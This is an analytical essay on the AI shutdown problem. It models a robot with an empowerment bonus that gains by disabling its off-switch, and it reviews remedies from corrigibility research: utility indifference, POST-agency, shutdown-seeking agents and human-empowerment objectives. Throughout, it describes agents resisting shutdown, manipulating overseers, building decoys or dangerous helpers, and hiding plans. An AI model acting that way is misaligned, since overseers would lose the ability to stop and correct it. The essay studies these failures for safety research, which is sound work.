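Suppose a designer gives the robot on the tiled floor an empowerment bonus of λ points per bit, on top of whatever it earns from its task. An overseer will press its off-switch with probability *p*, and the robot can pay *c* points to disable the switch first. Its task reward is the same either way. If *E* is its empowerment while it runs, and permanent shutdown scores zero, then

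- leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *p*) × λ × *E*, and
- disabling the switch is worth λ × *E* − *c*.

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever λ × *p* × *E* exceeds *c*. If λ = 1, the chance of a press is one in ten, and the open floor offers 4.64 bits over three steps, the robot would give up anything below 0.46 points to disable the switch.

The product λ × *p* × *E* is the option-loss term, the part of the robot's reason to resist that comes from losing options. If shutdown also made the robot lose *R* points of task reward by leaving a task unfinished, it would give up as many as *p* × (λ × *E* + *R*) points to resist.

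A smaller λ shrinks the term without removing it. At λ = 0.01 the robot would give up less than 0.005 points to disable the switch, but it would still disable it if doing so lost no points. A bonus that small would also do little to encourage exploration, which is a common reason for adding one.

### Paying the robot to be switched off

The designer might reward the robot for being shut down. A reward of 4.64 points exactly offsets the empowerment it loses on the open floor, so it has no reason to touch the switch there. But the reward is fixed, and the robot's empowerment changes as it moves.

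| Situation | Empowerment in bits | Gain from shutdown, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed four-tile room | 2.00 | +2.64 |
| Open floor | 4.64 | 0 |
| Open floor, with a vehicle that puts 100 tiles within reach | 6.64 | −2.00 |

In the sealed room, the robot would give up as much as 2.38 points to raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 1, but with the vehicle it would give up as much as 0.20 points to disable the switch. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until winning the lottery gives it a reason to stay on.

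They examine a repair called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, in which the payment changes with the agent's prospects. After any action,

payment = expected ordinary utility if nobody presses the switch − expected shutdown utility if somebody does.

If shutdown is worth nothing to the robot, the compensation is 2.00 points in the room, 4.64 on the floor and 6.64 with the vehicle. The robot expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it won't give up any points to change the odds of a press. Once somebody has pressed the switch, the compensation is fixed and the robot can't gain more by staying on, so it shuts down.

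This removes the option-loss term from the calculation above, but Soares and colleagues found that it creates other problems. One concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose the robot can build a helper that obeys the off-switch, or a slightly cheaper one that ignores it. The cheaper helper leaves the robot with 4.65 points instead of 4.64 if nobody presses the switch. If somebody does, the helper runs amok, which the shutdown utility function scores at −1,000. The payment then rises to 4.65 + 1,000, and the robot's total after a press is

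−1,000 + 1,004.65 = 4.65.

The robot therefore builds the dangerous helper to gain a hundredth of a point. It would do this no matter how much damage the helper might cause, because the compensating reward always makes up for the damage.

The robot may also press its own switch after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets the vehicle or ends up in the four-tile room. If it just watches, it can expect (6.64 + 2.00) / 2 = 4.32 points. If it first builds a small arm that presses the switch when the coin lands the wrong way, the switch stays unpressed only when the robot gets the vehicle. Its expected utility if the switch isn't pressed is then 6.64, and the points added for being switched off rise to match. So it builds the arm, even though pressing the switch doesn't change how the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its own switch might instead commit to doing something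 destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the switch.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expectation might fix the second problem. They were less hopeful about the first, because compensating the agent for lost utility is central to the method. They also pointed out that someone still has to define shutdown. A machine constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped immediately, but letting it finish could keep parts of the machine running for days.

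Penalizing the robot for disabling the switch is simpler. However, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli et al., 2025) proves that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that this forces the designer to rank the stop command above every other objective.

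The option-loss term on its own is easier to outweigh, because empowerment has a ceiling. A robot whose sensors can give a million different readings has at most 20 bits of empowerment, so with λ = 1 a penalty of 20 points would always be enough. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought to count as disabling the switch. Soares and colleagues expect that an agent with a reason to stay on will search for ways around that definition. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

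### Looking less far ahead

A shorter horizon makes *E* smaller. With λ = 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a press, the robot on the open floor would give up as much as 1.43 points to disable the switch if its horizon were 100 steps, 0.78 if it were ten, 0.46 if it were three and 0.23 if it were one.

The designer can do better by making the switch slow to disable. If disabling it takes ten steps and the robot looks only three steps ahead, the coming shutdown doesn't affect the robot's score until it is too late for the robot to prevent it. This doesn't protect against a quick method the designer overlooked, such as unplugging a cable.

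Short horizons also limit what an agent can do. Thornley proves that any agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give something up early to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, an agent whose goal is to discover facts might be willing to pass up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If a shutdown would keep it from discovering the 101, it would also give up the 50 to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more.

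Hudson (2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*) tries to keep the benefits of long-term planning while rewarding the agent only one step at a time. The designer first lets the agent refuse any shutdown without penalty. For each action, the agent predicts the long-run reward it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused shutdown. It receives that predicted reward immediately, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

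Say the robot can disable its switch for 0.3 points, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse shutdown | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Leave the switch, accept shutdown | 4.18 | 4.74 |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 4.34 | 4.44 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses shutdown if it can and otherwise disables the switch. After the transformation, it leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown. The option-loss term disappears because every score assumes that the shutdown won't happen. The arm that presses the switch after bad luck no longer helps either, because a robot that refused the shutdown would still be stuck in the four-tile room, so its prediction includes the bad luck.

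Hudson tested this in a small simulated world where an agent had to cross a tile that signaled it to shut down 90% of the time. The agent could first press a button to disable the tile. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button in 80% of 64 training runs. Agents with the transformed goal never pressed it, and they accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as the signal came. Ordinary agents that could refuse shutdown accepted it in only 8% of runs.

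These results are promising, but Hudson didn't test language models. The method also requires that disabling the switch always have some downside for the agent, because an agent with the transformed goal otherwise has no reason to avoid doing it. Me-too designers should worry most that the method gives every agent a working veto over its own shutdown and relies on a learned preference not to use it. Hudson replies that training reinforces acceptance with every action, so agents should learn it early. He adds that the preference doesn't depend on accurate predictions, since the same prediction sets the reward for accepting and for refusing.

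### Not comparing long lives with short ones

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent could prefer a ten-step trajectory with many options to a ten-step trajectory with few, but it would have no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any hundred-step trajectory.

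Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Anna is indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a biscuit to the tea makes her choose the tea. If she can't rank a career in law against one in music, a slightly higher salary in law may still not make her prefer it. Thornley wants agents that can't rank some options, because a small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference. Suppose a fact-finding agent could have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either. That makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent, and it either ranks the two lives in each pair or is indifferent between them, it can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

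Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these gaps acts as if it can't change its probability of running for any given length of time. Suppose the robot assumes a 10% chance of shutdown whatever it does. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 4.64 = 4.18 points, and disabling it for 0.3 points is worth 4.18 − 0.3 = 3.88, so the robot leaves it alone.

An empowerment bonus can undo this, however, because it rewards the robot for what it *could* do next. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will press the switch within the horizon, and the robot's actions don't affect that chance. The robot then scores 4.18 bits instead of 4.64 at every step, even if nobody ever presses the switch. Over ten steps, disabling the switch would earn it an extra 4.6 points without lengthening its life. Utility indifference has the same weakness if the switch still works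 after the robot's first decision. To fix this, the designer would have to calculate empowerment as if the switch did not exist.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in grid worlds to choose at random between running for a longer or shorter time, and to pursue their goal well in either case. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other agents, including language models.

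In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much. In the grid worlds, agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 1,000, an agent that picks each half the time collects 500.5 on average, while one that always picks the long game could collect 1,000. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best result for a game of the same length, and they acknowledge that this differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

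Hudson raises the more serious problem that unlikely events can dominate such an agent's choices. Suppose the robot comes to a bridge that leads to a huge floor worth 10 bits but will almost certainly collapse and destroy the robot. Because the robot treats its 90% chance of a long life as fixed, it values crossing at 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, more than twice the value of staying put. Thornley argues that these agents can still be useful, but a designer would need another way to stop them from crossing such bridges.

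### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. For the robot, this amounts to deliberately setting the fixed reward for shutdown too high. If its empowerment can never exceed 20 bits, a reward of 21 points makes it prefer shutdown everywhere. The option-loss term remains, but the reward always outweighs it.

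An agent whose goal is to be shut down would switch itself off immediately if nothing stopped it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where they are zero, and calls it fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson propose making such an agent useful by putting an obstacle between it and its off-switch. The obstacle can also make the switch a tripwire for a dangerous ability. For example, designers who worry about hacking could lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access once it has finished its tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

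Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into switching it off. A parcel robot might smash parcels until somebody shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers could then restart the agent in a better environment. For instance, they might respond to bad behaviour by shutting it down slowly, keeping it almost off, with too little computing power to cause more trouble. Doing its job would then be the faster way to shut down.

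That reply works for smashed parcels, but it is much less convincing for an agent that can threaten something its designers couldn't undo, since the most alarming threat may also be the quickest way to get switched off. Goldstein and Robinson admit they have no solution for every superintelligent agent, but they doubt that anyone can show a safe environment to be impossible. They also admit that the agent might resist changes to its goal, because a new goal would make shutdown less likely. It would then accept being switched off without being corrigible in the wider sense.

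### Would the remedies for reactance help?

People often stop resisting a restriction once they are sure of it, and in the phone-ban experiment they also came to value the lost freedom less. Certainty would affect the robot's actions but not its valuation. If an attempt to disable the switch works with probability *w*, the robot will sacrifice up to λ × *p* × *w* × *E* points to make the attempt. When *w* is zero, it will sacrifice nothing, but it still values being on at 4.64 bits and being off at zero. If somebody leaves a screwdriver within reach and *w* rises to 0.5, it will immediately sacrifice up to 0.23 points.

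*The Law of Stop* recommends safeguards that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as limits on what it can do before anyone needs to stop it. They would work on the robot by keeping *w* low, but overseers would have to maintain them for as long as it runs.

The formula doesn't account for politeness, so "please" and "must" have the same effect on the robot if they lead to the same outcomes. Advance notice, which may seem considerate to a person, could make the robot resist more. If the overseer says a press is now 90% likely, the most the robot would give up to prevent it rises from 0.46 points to 4.18.

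Giving the agent reasons to shut down doesn't help either, because empowerment doesn't depend on what the overseers want. Reasons might help with an agent that cares about people's preferences. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when he asks. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could do serious harm. Clark agrees that an agent unsure of its goal may have reason to welcome being overruled. Soares and colleagues are more doubtful. They imagine a machine that is uncertain how best to satisfy people, learns which drugs make them feel good, and then resists being switched off so that it can keep drugging them.

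Offering people a choice can make them less resistant even if they have to comply either way. Letting the robot choose between shutting down now and in a minute adds no option value if its final sensor reading is the same however it shuts down. Letting it choose where to stop would help only if that reading identified the tile it stopped on.

People feel no reactance over lacking a freedom they never expected. But telling the robot from the start that it will run for only an hour wouldn't change its score, because empowerment isn't measured against a baseline, such as what the robot expected. For the same reason, breaking a promise to the robot does no extra damage, though it might make a person furious.

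The remedies that transfer best change the options themselves. With a ten-step horizon, the robot would give up as much as 0.78 points to avoid a one-in-ten chance of permanent shutdown, but only about 0.10 if it were certain to restart after three steps.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models also write down how they want their models to respond to shutdown. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows a model to disagree openly with being shut down or retrained, but says it should not resist by illegitimate means such as deception, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. It says the model should give this a very high priority that doesn't depend on its other values, which resembles ranking the stop command above other objectives.

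But a written rule differs from an objective function. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, and the habits it learns need not include counting reachable states or sensing lost freedom. Clark describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make corrigibility stable. A model trained this way might accept shutdown without compensation because it never learned to treat shutdown as a loss.

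Training can also go wrong. As *The Law of Stop* notes, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions can teach an agent to avoid them or to seek them, and that only some learning methods prevent this. Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether a model had learned a general aversion to interfering with its shutdown button. A model rewarded for not blocking the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

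One mathematical model supports this kind of pessimism. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the situations it covers. In a new situation with many places where the agent could stay, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models learn general concepts. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one.

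Thorstad is right that training carries over to new situations, but this doesn't show how far a particular trained behavior will generalize. Language models have differed greatly in how they respond to shutdown, even from one version to the next. Developers could test for a general disposition to accept shutdown by training a model not to block its shutdown button, then giving it a way to avoid shutdown that the training never covered, such as a chance to build the decoy.

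## Agents that protect people's options instead of their own

Most of these remedies leave the agent valuing its own options or task and try to keep that from causing resistance. A designer could instead have the agent value the options of the people it serves. Switching the agent off is one of those options, so the agent might protect its off-switch out of the same aversion to losing options that leads a selfish agent to disable it.

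Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, developed this idea. Under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Robots have trouble interpreting words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani replaced the laws with three quantities that a robot could calculate:

- the person's empowerment, from the person's actions to what the person later senses,
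- the person's influence over the robot, from the person's actions to what the robot later senses, and
- the robot's own empowerment.

In the simplest version, the robot acts to raise a weighted sum of the three.

### Three scores for one switch

Suppose Anna owns the robot from the tiled floor, pressing its off-switch is permanent, and the switch is her only way of affecting what the robot senses. She can bring about roughly 8 distinguishable outcomes within the horizon on her own, and about 16 with the robot's help. A working off-switch adds the 8 outcomes she could reach alone after pressing it, for a total of about 24. Those 8 count separately because she can see whether the robot is running.

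| Situation | Anna's options | Anna's influence over the robot | Robot's own options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch disabled | 4.00 bits | 0 | 4.64 bits |
| Switch working, not pressed | 4.58 bits | 1 bit | 4.64 bits |
| After a press | 3.00 bits | 0 | 0 |

A press lowers all three scores. The robot does best if Anna has the switch and never uses it.

Anna will press the switch now with probability *p*, and the robot expects no press after that. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the expected scores are 4.58 − 1.58*p* for Anna's options, 1 − *p* for her influence and 4.64 × (1 − *p*) for the robot's own options. If it disables the switch, they are 4, 0 and 4.64. A robot that counts only Anna's options leaves the switch alone as long as *p* is below 0.37. Counting her influence as well raises the limit to 0.61, but weighting all three scores equally lowers it to 0.22.

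Salge and Polani found the same conflict in a simulation of a robot that shut down automatically whenever it came too close to a person. The robot's empowerment fell to zero inside this shutdown zone and began to drop around its edge. The person's influence was highest around the same edge, because there they could control whether the robot stopped by taking a step forward or back.

In a video game they describe, an empowerment-driven companion avoided standing where the player could shoot it. It became less likely to flee once its designers had it assume that the player would never kill it. For Anna's robot, this would be like setting *p* to zero, which removes the reason to disable the switch only as long as the robot keeps assuming that *p* is zero.

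Another problem with the influence score is that it rewards the robot for responding to Anna consistently, whatever the response is. A robot that plays a tune each time she presses the switch scores the same one bit as a robot that shuts down.

Salge and Polani conjecture that even a robot that maximized only a person's empowerment, and not its own, would keep itself working so it could continue helping, if it optimized over a long enough horizon.

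### When the help is worth more than the switch

If the robot counts only Anna's options, its decision depends on how useful it is to her.

| Outcomes with the robot's help | Switch disabled | Switch working | After a press | Leaves the switch alone if the chance of a press is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 100% |
| 16 | 4.00 bits | 4.58 bits | 3.00 bits | 37% |
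| 64 | 6.00 bits | 6.17 bits | 3.00 bits | 5.4% |
| 1,024 | 10.00 bits | 10.01 bits | 3.00 bits | 0.16% |

The more the robot can do for Anna, the less the switch adds to her options and the more she loses by pressing it. A very capable robot would therefore disable the switch for her sake unless it was almost sure she wouldn't use it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reach a similar result with a different measure of power. For each goal a person might have, their agent estimates the person's chance of achieving it, discounted for delay. It applies an exponent (they suggest 2) to each chance so that reliable options count for more, then adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of *k* goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power.

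In their example, a person has 100 bits of power while the agent is running and 90 while it is paused or after its destruction. A working pause button adds 1 bit. If the person keeps the agent paused for a fraction *p* of the time, their average power is

(1 − *p*) × 101 + *p* × 91 = 101 − 10*p*,

compared with 100 if the agent disables the button. On this simple average, the agent should allow pausing as long as *p* is below 10%. Heitzig and Potham's simulation of their full objective puts the limit at about one in eleven.

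A destroy button is different because the person never gets the lost power back. With the same numbers, their approximation implies that an agent giving each step 1% less weight than the one before would leave this button working only if the chance of a press were below about 0.1% per step. An agent that halves the weight at each step would tolerate a chance of up to about 9% per step.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since it would refuse only when refusing increases human power. But the agent acts on its own estimate of that power. If Anna's robot estimates that it gives her 64 outcomes when it really gives her 4, it will disable the switch when there is a 10% chance of a press. That leaves her with 2 bits, when she could have had 3 by switching it off. The agent is therefore most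 likely to block correction when it overestimates how much power it gives people, which is when they most need to correct it.

One of their suggested additions might help. The designer could make the agent assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even working to reduce people's power. They propose this to protect people from system failure, but the assumption would also give the agent a reason to value a working destroy button.

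### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability, which doesn't depend on how many options a person has. An agent has it if

- it is *obedient*, meaning that it and any agents it has built shut down whenever the person asks,
- it ensures that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with it, and
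- it is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not be expected to leave the person below some neutral level of wellbeing.

An agent that meets all three conditions can be expected to leave the person at or above the neutral level. Vigilance means that the person asks for a shutdown if they would do better with one, and obedience means that they get it. If they let the agent run, they expect to do at least as well as they would with a shutdown. Caution means that the shutdown outcome is itself at or above neutral.

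Counting options doesn't guarantee any of this. A robot with a dangerous plan could hide it from Anna without removing any of her 24 outcomes. She could still press the switch, but she wouldn't know she should, so the robot would have failed to ensure vigilance.

The robot could also make itself indispensable. Suppose it can increase the number of outcomes Anna can achieve with its help from 16 to 32, but only by letting her skills decline until the number she can achieve alone falls from 8 to 1. Her total rises from 24 to 33, so a robot that chooses by counting her options will do it. If having only one outcome she can achieve alone puts her below neutral, a cautious robot won't do it.

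Carey and Everitt show that a weaker standard, non-obstruction, would miss this problem. An agent is non-obstructive if the person does at least as well with it running as they would if it shut down, even after certain changes of mind. Suppose the robot makes Anna so dependent on it that her wellbeing is −5 while it runs and −10 after a shutdown. She rationally leaves it on, and it counts as non-obstructive, although her wellbeing would have been zero if she had never had it.

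Carey and Everitt's standard still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate a person into giving it more computing power, as long as the person was better off overall. The standard is also hard to implement, because vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. A designer who could specify that exactly could tell the agent to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as preferring small or reversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits.

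### Assistants trained to empower people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to a coding assistant. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over a program's future while they type predictable code, so an assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation of each program to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

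Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more (p = 0.015). The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. They didn't reliably find its suggestions more relevant.

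People may have liked the trained assistant just because it interrupted them less, but brevity doesn't explain all of the results. When another language model played the programmer, the assistant also led to more correct programs than versions trained or limited to make short suggestions. The method is only loosely related to empowerment, since it estimates how predictable the next piece of text is, not how many futures the programmer can reach. The experiments also didn't test switching the assistant off.

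These programmers worked alone, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 25-cell grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers then counted the layouts in which the bystander's empowerment over three steps was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

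| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

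Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

The percentages may overstate the harm compared with having no assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck, and in those cases an assistant that leaves the bystander alone counts as disempowering them.

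Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user achieved significantly less.

A plain sum lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham limit this by defining a group's power as

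−log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−*ξ* × that person's power),

where a larger *ξ* gives more protection to the people with the least power. Take eight people with 1 bit each and *ξ* = 3. Each contributes 1/8, so the sum is 1 and the group's power is 0. If one of them loses their last bit, that person alone contributes 1, and the group's power falls below 0 however much the other seven gain.

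Serving a group can also give an agent more reason to disable its off-switch. If one person can end help that a hundred others rely on, the agent has to weigh the extra option the switch gives that person against the risk it poses to everybody's options.

### Is empowering people almost enough?

Some writers on AI alignment claim that a safe AI would need to do almost nothing except empower humans. They argue that nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, knowledge and wealth, so the AI would not need a detailed model of what people value, which would go out of date as people changed. A capable AI must also be able to model both itself and other people, so making it pursue their empowerment instead of its own might take only a small change. These writers consider corrigibility unnecessary if the AI already has the right goal.

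Critics object that people often want fewer options. Tourists shut themselves in a submarine, protesters tie themselves to trees, and some people who are dying choose an assisted death where it is legal. An agent that maximized their empowerment would try to stop all of them. It would also have moved the students' self-imposed early deadlines to the last day of the course.

Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In a 2020 study by Du and colleagues, a program helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the program tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions, unlike one on the ground.

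A longer horizon doesn't obviously solve the problem. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead ignores lasting harm, but one that looks very far ahead might never let anyone spend their savings. Another critic imagines a machine that scrambles a person's every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because each action leads to a different future, but they have no idea which action leads to the future they want.

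Defenders reply that nobody would have to negotiate with an AI that aims to give them more choices. This is true when Anna wants more choices, but not when she wants to give some up, because the AI counts that as a loss. She would then need a way to overrule it, so the AI would still have to be corrigible.

Heitzig and Potham's measure deals with part of the objection because it accounts for how people actually behave, so the scrambling machine would score badly. Their agent would also carry out an irreversible order eventually, since otherwise the person couldn't achieve the order's goal. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation once and then obeys. But their proof assumes an agent that cares only about the person's present power. An agent that also cares about future power is more likely to overrule people for their own good, since Heitzig and Potham expect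 it to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person probably won't use them.

### Resenting a guardian

Suppose Anna wants to lock herself in until she finishes writing a book, and the robot keeps unlocking the door. It has given her more places to go but taken away her freedom to shut herself in. Reactance theory concerns specific freedoms, not the total number of options, so it predicts that she will resent the robot's interference if she believed the choice was hers.

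The experiments by Ellis and colleagues and Yang and colleagues don't test this prediction, because the programmers could ignore the help and the people on the grids were simulated. The thermostat study by Heatherly and colleagues comes closer, because a machine overrode the temperature people chose. People were less reactant when the machine told them the weather, so an explanation from the robot might calm Anna a little. Research on bans suggests that she would also mind less if she were sure the robot would never give in.

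Anna's resentment could then change what the robot does. If the robot counts only her options and its help gives her 16 possible outcomes, it will leave the switch alone while the chance that she will press it is below 37%. If its interference angers her enough to raise that chance from 20% to 50%, it will disable the switch to protect her options, which takes away a second freedom.
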